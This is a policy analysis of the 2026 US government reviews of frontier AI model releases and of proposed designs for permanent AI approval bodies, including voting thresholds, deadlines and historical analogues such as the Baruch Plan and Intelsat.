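OpenAI had been discussing GPT-5.6 with the administration since before Anthropic's shutdown. In June, two White House offices, one led by the National Cyber Director and the other by the president's science adviser, asked the company to start with a small group of approved customers, according to *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (Axios, 2026). *The US government asks OpenAI to slow its next model’s release* (Stan, 2026) calls this the first time the government had asked an American AI company to restrict a launch in advance. The April refusal was similar, but it concerned a model that Anthropic had already given to some customers.

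In practice, customer-by-customer approval meant that OpenAI sent officials customers' names and got feedback on them (Roytburg and Nolan, *OpenAI agrees to stagger rollout of its most powerful model*, 2026). CAISI tested the model, and OpenAI kept technical experts in Washington to answer questions. OpenAI released the model to the public on 9 July (Axios, *OpenAI releases GPT-5.6 and ChatGPT Work tool*, 2026), 13 days after the preview began.

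Those 13 days probably overstate the delay the government caused. OpenAI had planned for human testers to spend two more weeks attacking the model before the full launch. Altman had told staff he hoped for a wider release a couple of weeks after the preview, which is roughly when it happened. Talks with officials may have pushed back the preview itself, but nobody has published the original launch date.

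Altman said afterwards that OpenAI had made "many changes" during the talks (Smillie, 2026, *Altman says OpenAI made ‘many changes’ during talks with U.S*). He did not say what they were. If they fixed real weaknesses, the review was worth a short delay, but they could also have been concessions that did little for safety.

The reason for the review was also vague. An unnamed source told Axios that GPT-5.6 had "Mythos-like" capability. OpenAI said the model had not reached the Critical threshold for hacking in the company's own framework. In tests on the Firefox and Chrome browsers, the model found the beginnings of an attack but did not produce a working one. Both descriptions could be accurate, because the government had not defined "Mythos-like" and could set its threshold lower than OpenAI's.

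### No list of approvers

On 24 June, after OpenAI had shown its plans to senior officials, Lutnick spoke to Altman about GPT-5.6. Lutnick wanted to be sure that all the relevant parts of the government had tested and approved the model. The Decoder relayed a stronger message, a warning not to go ahead without sign-off from more agencies.

Nobody had published a list of the relevant agencies, and the executive order was a poor guide to them. It gave the leading roles to the Treasury, the NSA and CISA, and only consulting roles to Commerce and the two White House offices that made the request. In the weeks before the release, Altman negotiated with both Lutnick and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent.

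An applicant for an ordinary export licence knows which four departments will decide, and can treat a reviewing department's silence after 30 days as consent. A developer who doesn't know which agencies are involved can't assume this, because a silent agency might have no objection, might not have looked at the model yet, or might have no role at all.

This also makes bargaining harder. A company that applied to the UN's Iraq sanctions committee could find out that the United States placed most of the holds and focus on answering US questions. But OpenAI could satisfy two White House offices and then learn that another department wanted a say in the decision. Concessions made to the first two might not satisfy the third. Each official could also point to somebody else who had not yet agreed, so nobody was clearly responsible for the delay.

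An open list lets the government bring in agencies it didn't expect to need. If a model turned out to be unexpectedly good at designing nuclear equipment, for example, the government would want advice from the Energy Department. But a committee with fixed members can also ask outside experts for advice, without giving each of them a veto.

As in chip licensing, personal access to officials favours large companies. A start-up with a similar model probably could not keep engineers in Washington or reach two cabinet secretaries by phone.

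### "No such permission is required or granted"

Caputo and Curi reported that the administration had given GPT-5.6 a green light. A White House official disputed that description, saying that "no such permission is required or granted" and that decisions about releases "rest entirely with the companies". According to Smillie, OpenAI itself said it had received a green light from government leaders.

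The official's denial was probably legally correct for OpenAI, which had not received a letter like Anthropic's. OpenAI also said it had limited its preview at the government's request. But it agreed to do so just two weeks after Commerce had forced its main competitor to withdraw two models.

Kessler later made the threat fairly explicit at the July hearing. When Representative Ami Bera questioned whether the government could make the next developer come forward, Kessler replied that companies now knew BIS had "tools at our disposal" to limit a model's distribution if they did not follow the path in the executive order. *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (Congressional Research Service, 2026) had pointed out that a voluntary review leaves gaps if major developers decline to take part. The threat of another letter may close those gaps, but it also makes the review much less voluntary.

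Dean Ball, a former AI adviser to the Trump administration, called the result an "informal" licensing regime with no consistent rules. The government's denial that it grants approval makes this problem worse, because without a formal approval or refusal, a company kept waiting has no decision to appeal.

In mid-July, CNBC reported that the government had also taken over decisions about early access. Constantin (2026), in *The White House is now deciding who gets access*, writes that Anthropic's Glasswing partners and those in OpenAI's similar Daybreak programme would need official approval under a programme called Gold Eagle. Quartz (2026) describes the plan as a central government body with authority over which partners get new models. The White House again called participation voluntary, and CNBC's account relies on unnamed sources. If this account is accurate, developers would at least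 know which office's approval they needed.

### Security or politics?

Critics suspected that the administration was punishing Anthropic. Early in 2026 the company fell out with the Pentagon over the use of its models in classified settings, because it refused to allow them to be used for domestic mass surveillance and autonomous warfare. The Pentagon then labelled Anthropic a "supply chain risk", a designation it usually reserves for foreign adversaries, according to Axios' *Washington has a new Anthropic problem* (2026). The Decoder considered the dispute a likely factor in the June shutdown.

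The treatment of similar models partly supports this suspicion. Commerce did not restrict GPT-5.5, which could write the same exploit code as Fable 5 if Anthropic's tests are right. OpenAI received a request before its next launch. Anthropic received a binding order after a launch, even though it had spent weeks beforehand testing Fable 5's safeguards with the government.

Other evidence points to a real security concern. The administration restricted GPT-5.6 within two weeks of the letter to Anthropic, on much the same grounds. The researcher Jeffrey Ladish, quoted in thezvi's *White House Will Ad Hoc Decide Who Can Individually Access GPT-5.6*, called this "decent evidence" that the government had not simply been targeting Anthropic. Officials may have restricted OpenAI partly to look even-handed, but they had been discussing GPT-5.6 with the company since before the shutdown.

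Parts of the government also wanted Anthropic's technology. Axios' *Trump officials negotiating access to Anthropic's Mythos despite blacklist* (2026) reported that officials were negotiating access to Mythos for federal agencies in April. Axios' *New frontier of AI forces Trump's heavy hand* (2026) reported that by May the White House was preparing guidance that would let agencies bypass the Pentagon's label. These efforts are hard to reconcile with a plan to ruin the company, though the Pentagon and the White House may have had different aims.

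The settlement commitments that Lutnick listed all concerned security, and none gave the Pentagon what it had asked for. If Commerce had lifted the controls in return for military use of Anthropic's models, that would have been strong evidence of politicisation.

The two companies cannot be cleanly compared. Fable 5 was already on sale, and Amazon had reported a way around its safeguards. GPT-5.6 had not been released, so asking OpenAI to wait was enough. The fairest comparison would be with how Commerce treated a released OpenAI model after a similar report.

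Officials were probably genuinely concerned about both companies' models. The dispute with the Pentagon may have made them more willing to use their harshest measure against Anthropic, but the evidence for that is circumstantial.

### The unpublished framework

On 3 August, the White House announced that it had completed the review framework by the order's deadline, but it would not disclose the contents, The Next Web reported. The next day, officials went over the framework with OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft and others (Forlini, 2026, *‘Baffling’: White House won’t publicly release AI model evaluation framework*). The companies at the meeting agreed to the arrangement. Fortune (2026) reported that the public and much of the industry still did not know which models the arrangement covered or who the trusted partners were.

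Publishing the tests themselves could let a developer train its model to score just below the threshold, and might show attackers which weaknesses worry the government most. De Mooy accepts that officials should classify some technical details, but points out that export rules have long included public thresholds, such as the length of encryption keys, while the government kept its methods of assessment secret. A company could then work out whether it needed a licence without learning how officials would judge its product.

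Choosing a public threshold is harder for AI models. De Mooy notes that several laws and bills base theirs on the amount of computing power a developer uses for training. Developers can measure this in advance, but later improvements can make a model more dangerous without pushing it over the threshold. She therefore suggests using such a number only to decide which models to examine, and then testing what those models can do.

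She also objects that nobody outside the process knows when the 30 days begin, what would justify an extension, or what happens when they run out. The last point determines whether the 30 days are a real limit or only a target. Companies that have seen the framework may know the answers, but their smaller competitors don't, which makes it harder for them to plan a launch.

Altman expected OpenAI's next review to be "much smoother" than the one for GPT-5.6. GPT-6 Astra went through a voluntary government review before its September release, but neither OpenAI nor the government seems to have published how long the review took. De Mooy wants annual figures on how many models the government reviews, how long the reviews last and how they end. Without them, outsiders can't check whether reviews have become faster since July.

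Thezvi argued in June that the new policy slowed model releases but not development inside the companies. He put the American lead over Chinese developers at roughly nine months, so a two-month review would reduce the lead of publicly released American models to about seven months. He thought the first few weeks of a review added little delay, because companies need that time for other preparations anyway.

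### The testing centre's independence

Both companies' cases relied on CAISI, which has a budget of $10 million a year, about an eighth of its British counterpart's. In April the government hired a director for CAISI and fired him within days, and his replacement resigned a few months later. The head of CAISI's parent institute has been filling in since. De Mooy writes that, a few days after Trump signed the June order, the administration reportedly told CAISI to stop publishing its assessments.

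By November the centre had been renamed the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). Two former officials, speaking anonymously, said that officials there had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office, according to Associated Press' *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety* (2026). The White House did not answer specific questions about the centre.

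CAISI was never fully independent, since it belongs to the department whose secretary signed the letters to Anthropic. But its job was to measure what a model could do, while the White House also negotiates with the companies and wants the American industry to lead. If a White House office sees the results first, it can withhold an awkward finding or press for a milder one. Outsiders had some chance of noticing such interference when the centre still published its reports.

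Supporters of the move told the Associated Press that it could bring the centre more influence and perhaps more money. A warning might also get a faster response if it went straight to the president's staff. The critics fear that officials will alter or mute the centre's findings, but they gave no example of this.

### The Super Intelligence Force

On 4 October Trump put Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, in charge of a new task force to coordinate federal policy on AI. The Associated Press's *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton* (2026) lists three other members: the chairman of the Federal Trade Commission, the Pentagon's chief technology officer and the director of the government's personnel office. The task force reports to Trump and his chief of staff, Susie Wiles. None of these four comes from Commerce or the Treasury, whose secretaries handled the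 talks over GPT-5.6.

The Force has 120 days to make recommendations (MeriTalk, 2026), so its deadline is about 1 February 2027. Clayton said in October that how companies report incidents was a central priority, and that mandatory reporting was under consideration. He wanted the government to be "the cop on the beat" without holding developers back.

In early December 2026, the Force was an advisory group and did not approve models. It could recommend a single reviewer with public rules, or become another office whose agreement developers think they need. Anthropic lost its two newest models for 19 days but still wants the government to be able to block unsafe releases, provided a law sets out a fair and transparent process.

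## Proposals for permanent AI approval bodies

The US government's 2026 interventions left companies unsure who had to agree to a release, and by when. A law creating a permanent approval body would have to settle who sits on it, what needs its approval, who can block approval, what vote is required, how long the body has to decide, and what happens if it reaches no decision. Most proposals answer only some of these questions. Voting rules are especially hard to settle when rival great powers are involved, as the United States and the Soviet Union found in 1946.

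### The Baruch Plan and the veto over punishment

On 14 June 1946 Bernard Baruch, an American financier, presented his government's plan for atomic energy to a United Nations commission. His speech, reproduced in Atomic Archive's *The Baruch Plan* (1946), proposed an international Atomic Development Authority. He took the idea from an American study, the Acheson-Lilienthal Report. According to the encyclopaedia entry *Baruch Plan*, the report recommended that the authority be the sole owner of the technology and promote its peaceful use.

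Under the UN Charter, the Security Council could punish a country only if all five permanent members agreed, so each of them could block its own punishment. Baruch also wanted "no veto to protect those who violate their solemn agreements" on atomic energy, as quoted in *312 Evatt to Chifley and Makin*, an Australian diplomatic cable. He said he was concerned with the veto only as it affected this problem.

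The Soviet delegate, Andrei Gromyko, rejected the plan in July. Nuremberg Media's *Andrei Gromyko Flatly Rejects Baruch Plan at United Nations* (2021), which leans towards the Soviet side, explains that the authority would have decided by majority vote and that the majority "clearly belonged to the United States".

The commission's vote supports this objection. Kihss (1946) reported in *1946: Creating the Postwar World* that the commission adopted the plan on 30 December by ten votes to none, with the Soviet Union and Poland abstaining. Requiring a two-thirds majority would not have protected the Soviet Union either, because blocking a decision would have taken five of the twelve members and the Soviet Union had only one ally.

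The American argument was also reasonable, because if a permanent member could build bombs in secret and then veto the response, the other countries would have disarmed for nothing. In October Baruch said the United States would not sign any atomic agreement that included a veto, according to Papers Past's *United States' Stand*. But Time's *International Faces to the Sun* reported that delegates privately called his veto clause "unrealistic". Changing the voting rule would not have made it easier to punish a great power without a war.

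Baruch's plan also needed the Security Council's approval, but the Soviet Union vetoed it in June 1948. Without an agreement, the United States and the Soviet Union were both free to build bombs. The delay helped the Soviet Union, which tested its first bomb in 1949. The University of Maryland Digital Archive's *Baruch Plan for International Control of Atomic Energy* notes that Stalin and his foreign minister, Molotov, did not necessarily think an agreement was possible or even desirable. If so, a different voting rule might not have saved the plan.

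Vetoes would be a problem for an international AI body that included both the United States and China. A government that expects to lose most votes will not join without a veto, but the body can't act against a government that has one.

### Amodei's outline of 30 November 2026

National proposals avoid this problem because a government can bind companies without their consent. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, published one on 10 June 2026, two days before the Commerce Department's letter made his company switch off its newest models. In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Amodei (2026) complained that legislation moves far more slowly than AI. He wanted the government to have legal power to block dangerous releases, according to Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026). The Decoder's *Dario Amodei's new essay reads like a Cold War playbook* reports that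 he compared this with the inspections aircraft must pass before the Federal Aviation Administration lets them fly.

On 30 November, Amodei followed this with an outline for legislation in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026). Companies would have to assess a model's risks before training it or using it internally. Government agencies, or private testers they licensed, would then run mandatory tests. InfoCom's *Ο επικεφαλής της Anthropic προτείνει όρια στην εκπαίδευση μοντέλων* (2026), a Greek news report, notes that the tests and the power to block would both cover more than public releases. The table lists the decisions involved.

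| Decision | Who could stop it | Time allowed | If the agency does nothing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Releasing a model, or training or using one internally | The government, if the risk to the public is unacceptable | Not stated | Apparently goes ahead after the required tests |
| Using a much more capable model to improve later models | Nobody case by case, because every such model has to wait | 60 to 90 days at first, though an agency could extend this "substantially" | Allowed when the wait ends |
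| Training or using a model that passes a capability threshold without matching safeguards | A qualified agency | Not stated | Not stated |

Amodei suggests the federal testing centre CAISSI as the agency, though its independence from the White House is in doubt. He doesn't propose a multi-member board, so there is no voting rule. He wants a "well-defined administrative process" to prevent "arbitrary, secretive judgement calls", the kind of decision Anthropic had complained about in June. But he leaves Congress to define that process, including any deadline or right of appeal.

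The aircraft comparison suggests that a model would need a certificate before release, so an agency could block it by doing nothing. The November wording suggests that the agency would have to act to stop a release. Legislators would have to choose between the two, and their choice would determine whether the developer or the public bears the risk of a slow agency.

The waiting period is meant to give people time to study a new model before the company uses it to build the next one. It does not delay sales to customers. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, estimated its effect with a forecasting model, assuming that the rule began in January 2027 and applied to every improvement. In the median result, the rule delayed the point at which AI could fully automate AI research by about two months, and the point at which it could do nearly all white-collar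 work by three and a half to five months. He stresses that both figures are very uncertain.

Anthropic is trying its own 14-day wait, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put 'speed limit' on AI*. Lifland expects the wait to delay the same milestones by about two and four weeks, respectively, if the company continues it.

Since Amodei sets no upper limit on extensions, an agency could turn a 90-day wait into an indefinite hold, like those on Iraq's contracts. A bill could prevent this by requiring the agency to publish its reasons each time it extended the wait.

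Amodei also considered limiting the computing power that companies spend on AI research. He prefers blocking models that lack safeguards because this gives companies a reason to develop better safeguards, according to Johnson (2026), in *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security*. Lifland prefers the limit on computing power because it would not require an agency to judge each model. He thinks such judgements will be contested whoever makes them, because the science of assessing AI risks is too weak. A uniform limit has the disadvantage of slowing careful companies as well as careless ones.

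The assessments may also be easy to game. In *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, thezvi doubts that a law could define a risk report well enough to stop a determined company from gaming it. As a partial answer, Amodei proposes placing outside evaluators inside every frontier company, with roughly the same access as employees. The evaluators could not block a model, but they could tell the agency about problems missing from the company's own report. According to thezvi, companies that have already promised such access are not fully providing it, partly to protect their trade secrets.

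### Would the rules protect Anthropic from competition?

Terry (2026), in *Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI*, reports that Amodei's appeal was poorly received outside Anthropic. David Sacks, who co-chairs the President's council of science advisers, accused the company of seeking rules that would hurt its smaller rivals.

Sacks said that Anthropic's lobbyists were pressing Congress to define frontier models as those trained with at least 10^25 computing operations, according to OhmyNews' *다리오 아모데이의 AI 속도조절론, 속내는 경쟁자 죽이기?*. Today's leading models use about 10^27, a hundred times as many. HotAir's *Anthropic's Dario Amodei* (2026) states that the California and New York laws set the line at 10^26. Sacks also argued that a start-up adapting a freely downloadable model of that size would presumably have to follow the same rules as Anthropic.

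In his essay, Amodei denied intending to hamper smaller companies and said that the rules Anthropic supports apply "entirely or disproportionately to frontier companies". If Sacks described the draft correctly, its threshold of 1% of the frontier fits that claim poorly. How much it would hurt small companies depends on what the agency would require for a model just above the threshold. A full review costing $2 million, for example, would add 0.2% to the cost of a $1 billion training run but 20% to the cost of a $10 million one. A short notification to the agency would cost both companies very little.

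An agency would have good reason to be stricter with developers of open-weight models, even if no competitor asked it to, because anybody can download these models and nobody can recall the copies. Exempting everyone who adapts an approved model would help start-ups, but it would also exempt people who remove the model's safeguards.

HotAir makes a different accusation, that the outside evaluators would come from organisations tied to Anthropic by money and personal relationships. Its support for this is mostly insinuation, but few organisations can test a frontier model, and Anthropic already works with three of them: METR, SecureBio and Accenture. If companies chose and paid their own testers, the testers would have a reason to go easy on them. Amodei compares the evaluators with bank supervisors and says they could work for the government or for private organisations it licensed. The government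 could lower the risk of capture by assigning evaluators to companies and paying them from a common fee.

The entrepreneur Brivael Le Pogam worries more about the officials. According to Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026), he calls the regulator the plan's single point of failure and argues that Amodei devotes pages to controlling AI but none to controlling the people who could switch it off. Le Pogam overlooks the plan's demand for a defined administrative process, though he is right that the outline has little detail on it.

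Amodei would also keep other checks. Companies could still be sued for harm even if they had followed the federal rules, and states could pass stricter rules. Liability could help if the agency approved something dangerous, but stricter state laws would not help a developer that the agency had wrongly refused. Those laws could also add veto players, because a developer that wanted to sell one model nationwide would need approval from every state with its own licensing body.

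Anthropic cites its own restraint as evidence of good faith, including a delay of at least six weeks before it begins training its next model. One critic quoted by HotAir suspected that the company had simply missed its schedule. Amodei said the delay was meant to improve security and that no incident had caused it, but outsiders can't check this without the original timetable.

### Delay and the American lead over China

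President Trump has argued that rules should be lighter because China could catch up. HotAir objects that the proposed law would apply only to American labs, while Chinese labs released new flagship models nearly every month in 2026.

Amodei estimates, according to Freedom Bunker, that American laboratories are rarely more than six to twelve months ahead of Chinese ones. If Lifland's median is right, a waiting period that delayed the automation of white-collar work by five months would use up most of a six-month lead but less than half of a twelve-month one. China's progress depends partly on American technology, so slower American work might slow Chinese companies too.

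Amodei replies that the United States should protect its lead by stopping shipments of chips and chipmaking equipment to China, cutting off remote access to data centres, and guarding models against theft. Those measures might give the United States enough time for the reviews, but they require the export licensing system to work much better than it did in 2025.

Lifland thinks this is not enough. He believes that making superintelligent AI safe will take many years of slower development, far longer than any lead the United States has over China, and therefore requires an agreement with China. He would pause AI research as soon as possible and try to negotiate that agreement. Amodei considers a pause both infeasible and undesirable, because authoritarian states might build powerful AI first.

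An approval body that covers only American developers leaves a gap, even if American laboratories stay ahead. Chinese open-weight models cost up to 30 times less to run, according to HotAir, and American companies already depend on them. A customer who could not get an unapproved American model could download a Chinese one that no American agency had examined. Closing the gap would mean restricting which models Americans may use, a much larger power than licensing a handful of companies.

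### Bills in Congress

A permanent body with binding powers needs a law, and Trump opposes binding rules on AI. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that the November elections gave Democrats at least 259 seats in the House and 56 in the Senate. The podcast host Rob Wiblin notes that a bill normally needs 60 votes in the Senate, while overriding a presidential veto takes 67 there and 290 in the House. If every Democrat voted for it, a licensing bill would need four Republican senators to pass, and eleven Republican senators and 31 Republican representatives to override a veto.

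Wiblin expects that AI rules could get 60 votes in the Senate, but thinks it would be hard to win enough support to override a veto without weakening the rules until they were of little use. He suggests adding AI measures, such as proper funding for CAISSI, to bills that the President can't easily reject, like the annual defence bill. If Trump vetoed a separate AI bill, nothing would change, but vetoing the defence bill would also hold up military policy and funding.

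The bills themselves create very different powers:

- The Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, which Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal introduced in 2025, would make developers take part in an Energy Department testing programme before deploying an advanced model. It requires them to take part, not to pass. The department would recommend a permanent system of oversight to Congress later.
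- The AI Overwatch Act would let Congress block licences for advanced chips. Under a 1983 Supreme Court ruling, Congress can overturn an executive decision only by passing a law, which the President may veto. If he supported a sale, opponents would therefore need two-thirds of both houses to stop it.
- A bill from Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar would permanently ban superintelligent AI, according to Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown, Experts and Lawmakers Warn* (2026). A ban leaves no approvals to vote on, but somebody would still have to decide which models it covered.

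Bills that have not passed when the new Congress meets in January will lapse, and their sponsors will have to reintroduce them. Lau and colleagues report that the likely next Speaker, Hakeem Jeffries, has not ruled out a special House panel on AI, but that some incoming committee leaders are lobbying against it to protect their jurisdictions. Sending a bill through several committees would give each chair a chance to delay it.

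### Votes weighted by investment

*Intelsat as a Model for International AGI Governance* (MacAskill and Hadshar, 2025) draws on the example of the organisation that built the first global communications satellite network. Intelsat began in 1964 under American leadership and gave members votes in proportion to their investment. The United States started with about 61% of the votes.

Important decisions at first needed votes that exceeded the largest member's share by at least 12.5 percentage points. The United States held 61%, so the threshold was 73.5%. It could block any of these decisions, but needed partners with at least 12.5% of the votes to pass one.

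Permanent rules took effect in 1973 and capped any one governor's vote at 40%. A decision passed if at least four governors with two-thirds of the votes supported it, or if all but three governors did, regardless of their voting shares. A governor with 40% could block the first kind of majority alone, because the others had only 60%, but needed three allies to block the second. On a board of 25, for example, 22 governors could overrule the United States.

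This arrangement gave the largest investor strong protection but required it to find some support before it could block everyone else. If the Iraq sanctions committee had required three allies for every hold, the United States and Britain could not have blocked contracts by themselves. That would have sped up the harmless contracts and might have let through some dangerous ones.

Intelsat, which weighted votes by investment, is a better model for a joint AI project than for an approval body. A country that paid for more of the satellites had more to lose from a bad decision. If an approval body used the same rule, the countries that had invested most in AI would have the most votes on whether their own models were safe. The rule also did little to attract the Soviet Union, which stayed outside Intelsat and founded its own organisation, Intersputnik, in 1971. China might respond to an American-led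 AI body in the same way. HotAir notes that the state-run Global Times called Amodei's September essay a "Cold War playbook" full of provisions against China.

### Certifying countries

*International Governance of Civilian AI* (Trager et al., 2023) proposes an international organisation that would certify countries instead of individual companies or models. It would check whether a government enforced agreed safety standards on its AI industry. Members could then refuse to import products containing AI from uncertified countries, or to export chips and other inputs to them.

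Having each government impose the penalties under its own trade laws avoids part of the dispute over the Baruch Plan. No council would have to vote on punishing a great power, so a veto in the organisation could not stop members from restricting trade. If certification were left to a central vote, a government could still abuse that vote by opposing a rival's certification to keep the rival's products out. Published standards would make this easier to detect, because any refusal would have to be based on a failure that inspectors could check.

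Certification also gives non-member countries a reason to join. If most large markets required it, a country that stayed out to develop AI faster would lose customers and suppliers. This would matter less to a country with a large home market and its own chip industry, and China is building both.

### A ban that only agreement could lift

*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, a 2025 draft by researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, would have the United States and China lead a coalition to halt dangerous AI development. It would ban training runs above 10^24 operations. Sacks says today's frontier models use a thousand times that many. Members would track AI chips and check how their owners used them.

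The default under this draft is refusal, and no company could apply for an exception simply because its own tests looked good. If raising the limit required the consent of both leading governments, either could keep the ban in place after the other wanted to end it, much as any permanent member of the UN Security Council could keep the sanctions on Iraq. People who think superintelligence could kill everyone would consider this an advantage.

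The draft acknowledges that new training methods could make the limit less effective. The coalition would then have to lower it, and a veto over that change would favour whichever country had found the better methods. A treaty could avoid this by letting either government lower the limit for a fixed period but requiring both to agree before raising it. However, a government that was behind could use that power to stop its rival, so both would have to trust the evidence for each reduction.

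## Thresholds, deadlines and tie-breaking rules compared

Most proposals for permanent AI approval bodies don't specify how many members must agree to a release, or what happens if they never do. An invented example shows how much these rules matter. Five reviewers independently examine every new model. Each has a 20% chance of passing a dangerous model and a 90% chance of passing a safe one.

### How many consents?

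If p is the probability that one reviewer passes a model, all five pass it with probability p^5. Exactly four pass it with probability 5 × p^4 × (1 − p), because any of the five could be the one who refuses. Exactly three pass it with probability 10 × p^3 × (1 − p)^2, because there are ten possible pairs of refusers.

For a dangerous model, p is 0.2, so unanimity lets through 0.2^5, or 0.03%, of such models. A four-of-five rule adds the cases with one refusal (0.64%), bringing the total to 0.7%. A three-of-five rule also adds the cases with two refusals (5.12%), bringing it to 5.8%. The same calculation with p at 0.9 gives the figures for safe models. The table also shows the expected mistakes among 1,000 models if 100 are dangerous.

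| Consents needed | Dangerous models passed | Safe models passed | False approvals per 1,000 | False refusals per 1,000 | Average wait for the consents |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All five | 0.03% | 59% | 0.03 | 369 | 23 days |
| Four of five | 0.7% | 92% | 0.7 | 73 | 13 days |
| Three of five | 5.8% | 99% | 5.8 | 8 | 8 days |
| Any one | 67% | 99.999% | 67 | 0.01 | 2 days |

For every thousand models, requiring five consents instead of four stops 0.64 more dangerous ones but refuses another 295 safe ones. That is worthwhile only if releasing a dangerous model does at least 461 times as much harm as refusing a safe one. Requiring four consents instead of three refuses only about 13 more safe models for each additional dangerous one stopped. Somebody who puts the ratio of harms at 50 should therefore want four of five, while somebody who thinks a dangerous model could kill millions of people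 might still want unanimity. If half of all models were dangerous, the break-even ratio would fall to about 51 for requiring five consents and 1.4 for requiring four.

As in the earlier calculation for five parallel reviews, the waits assume that each review takes 10 days on average and that all the reviewers consent. The body then has three consents when the first three reviews finish, after about 8 days. Refusals lengthen the wait under a majority rule, because the body may need a fourth or fifth review to reach a majority. Allowing for this, the three-of-five rule decides on a safe model in just under 10 days on average.

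A majority rule saves the most time when one reviewer is much slower than the rest. If four reviewers each average 10 days and the fifth averages 60, collecting all five consents takes about 64 days, but collecting three takes only about 10.

### Shared evidence and shared pressure

Unanimity's very low rate of false approvals depends on the five people making their mistakes independently. Suppose that in a quarter of cases all five rely on the same test report and vote the same way, though each is still right as often as before. Unanimity then passes 0.25 × 20% + 0.75 × 0.03%, or about 5.0% of dangerous models, more than 150 times as many as before. A four-of-five rule passes 5.5%, so requiring the fifth consent adds very little protection, yet it raises the share of safe models refused from 9% to 33%.

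Better evidence can improve safety more than another veto. If separate tests reduced the share of cases with common evidence from 25% to 5%, a four-of-five rule would approve 1.6% of dangerous models, fewer than a unanimity rule would approve using the shared report.

Pressure to approve has a similar effect, for example when a company has already announced a launch date. Dewan's working paper *When Consensus Acquits* models the Sanhedrin, the ancient Jewish court that tried capital cases, as a court that somebody may have captured. Under one of its rules, a defendant went free if every judge voted to convict. Dewan argues that this rule makes sense if a captured court always convicts unanimously, because a single dissent then shows that the judges were free to disagree.

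The same reasoning applies to the five reviewers. Suppose there is a 10% chance that pressure makes all of them approve, whatever they found. If one model in ten is dangerous, a model approved five to nil has a 1.7% chance of being dangerous, compared with 0.2% for one approved four to one. A four-to-one approval is more trustworthy than a unanimous one whenever the chance of such pressure is above about 1.1%.

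Few governments would accept a rule that a model must be refused if every reviewer approves it. The rule could also fail if whoever is pressuring the reviewers tells one of them to dissent, though Dewan argues that this would be harder for a captor. A less drastic precaution, which the Sanhedrin also used, is to have the most junior members vote first, before they know what their superiors think.

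### The cost of deciding and the cost of losing

James Buchanan and Gordon Tullock's *The Calculus of Consent* (1962) explains how to choose a voting threshold. A group's decisions can harm members who voted against them. This harm falls as the threshold rises, and reaches zero under unanimity because nobody can be outvoted. But a higher threshold makes agreement take more time and bargaining, especially when each remaining member can hold out for a concession. The best threshold minimizes the combined total of harm and bargaining effort, and need not be a simple majority. A group should require more agreement for decisions that could badly hurt the losing side.

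How hard it is to reach a decision also depends on the number of members. *In the Shadow of the Vote*, Golub's 1999 study of European Community law-making, gives an example. From the Community's early years until the time of the study, passing a law by qualified majority took about five-sevenths of the governments' weighted votes. Yet the share of possible coalitions with enough votes to pass one fell from nearly 22% before 1973 to under 10% after Spain and Portugal joined in 1986.

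Buchanan and Tullock's argument fits an approval body less well than it fits a club, because many people who would be hurt by a bad decision have no vote. Five officials could unanimously release a model that harms the public. A unanimity rule can also hurt people who wanted the release, such as patients waiting for a medical tool, because one member can keep the ban in place against everyone else's wishes.

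In the 1980s the economists Raaj Sah and Joseph Stiglitz compared two ways of arranging reviewers who make mistakes. In a hierarchy, a project needs each reviewer's approval in turn. In what they called a polyarchy, any one reviewer can approve it. With two of the reviewers from the example, a hierarchy passes 4% of dangerous models and 81% of safe ones, while a polyarchy passes 36% and 99%. A hierarchy works better when many proposals are bad or a bad one does great harm, and a polyarchy when most proposals are good and mistakes do little harm.

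A hierarchy, in which reviewers work one after another, passes the same models as a parallel review that requires unanimity. It takes longer if everyone consents, but it can stop at the first refusal, so rejecting a dangerous model takes only 1.25 reviews on average. An approval body that receives many hopeless applications could therefore save work by having one member screen them first.

A polyarchy can also exist without anybody designing it. If five countries each license models and customers can buy from any of them, a developer that four countries have refused needs approval only from the fifth. Requiring unanimity inside one country's body gives little protection against this.

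### Voting against one's own findings

So far each reviewer has voted according to their own findings. Feddersen and Pesendorfer (1998), in *Convicting the Innocent*, showed why jurors might not do this when a conviction must be unanimous. One juror's vote changes the verdict only if all the others vote to convict. A juror who thinks the defendant is innocent may therefore vote to convict, reasoning that if their vote matters, the others have all seen signs of guilt and are probably right.

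A reviewer whose tests look alarming can reason in the same way. If one model in ten is dangerous, the alarming result alone raises the probability of danger to 47%. But a refusal changes the outcome only if the other four reviewers pass the model. If all four pass it and are following their own findings, the probability of danger is 0.2%. A reviewer who considers releasing a dangerous model 20 times as bad as refusing a safe one would then pass the model despite the alarming result.

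If every reviewer reasons like this, the other four approvals become weaker evidence. In equilibrium, reviewers with alarming results vote to approve the model about 32% of the time. A unanimity rule then lets through 1.9% of dangerous models and 70% of safe ones. Requiring four of five approvals would let through only 0.7% of dangerous models and 92% of safe ones, and would give these reviewers no reason to vote against their findings. In Feddersen and Pesendorfer's jury model, enlarging a jury that must be unanimous can make it more likely to convict an innocent person.

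Experiments support part of the theory. In *An Experimental Study of Jury Decision Rules* (2000), groups of three or six people decided by majority or unanimity, and some groups could discuss the case first. Under unanimity, many subjects voted for the equivalent of conviction even when their private information pointed to innocence. But the theory predicted individual votes better than it predicted the groups' decisions.

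Coughlan (2000), in *In Defense of Unanimous Jury Verdicts*, replied that real jurors can talk to each other and that a divided jury leads to a mistrial, not an automatic acquittal. Approval bodies are similar in both respects, since reviewers usually discuss a case and can look at it again. A reviewer who can show colleagues an alarming result has less need to guess what their votes mean.

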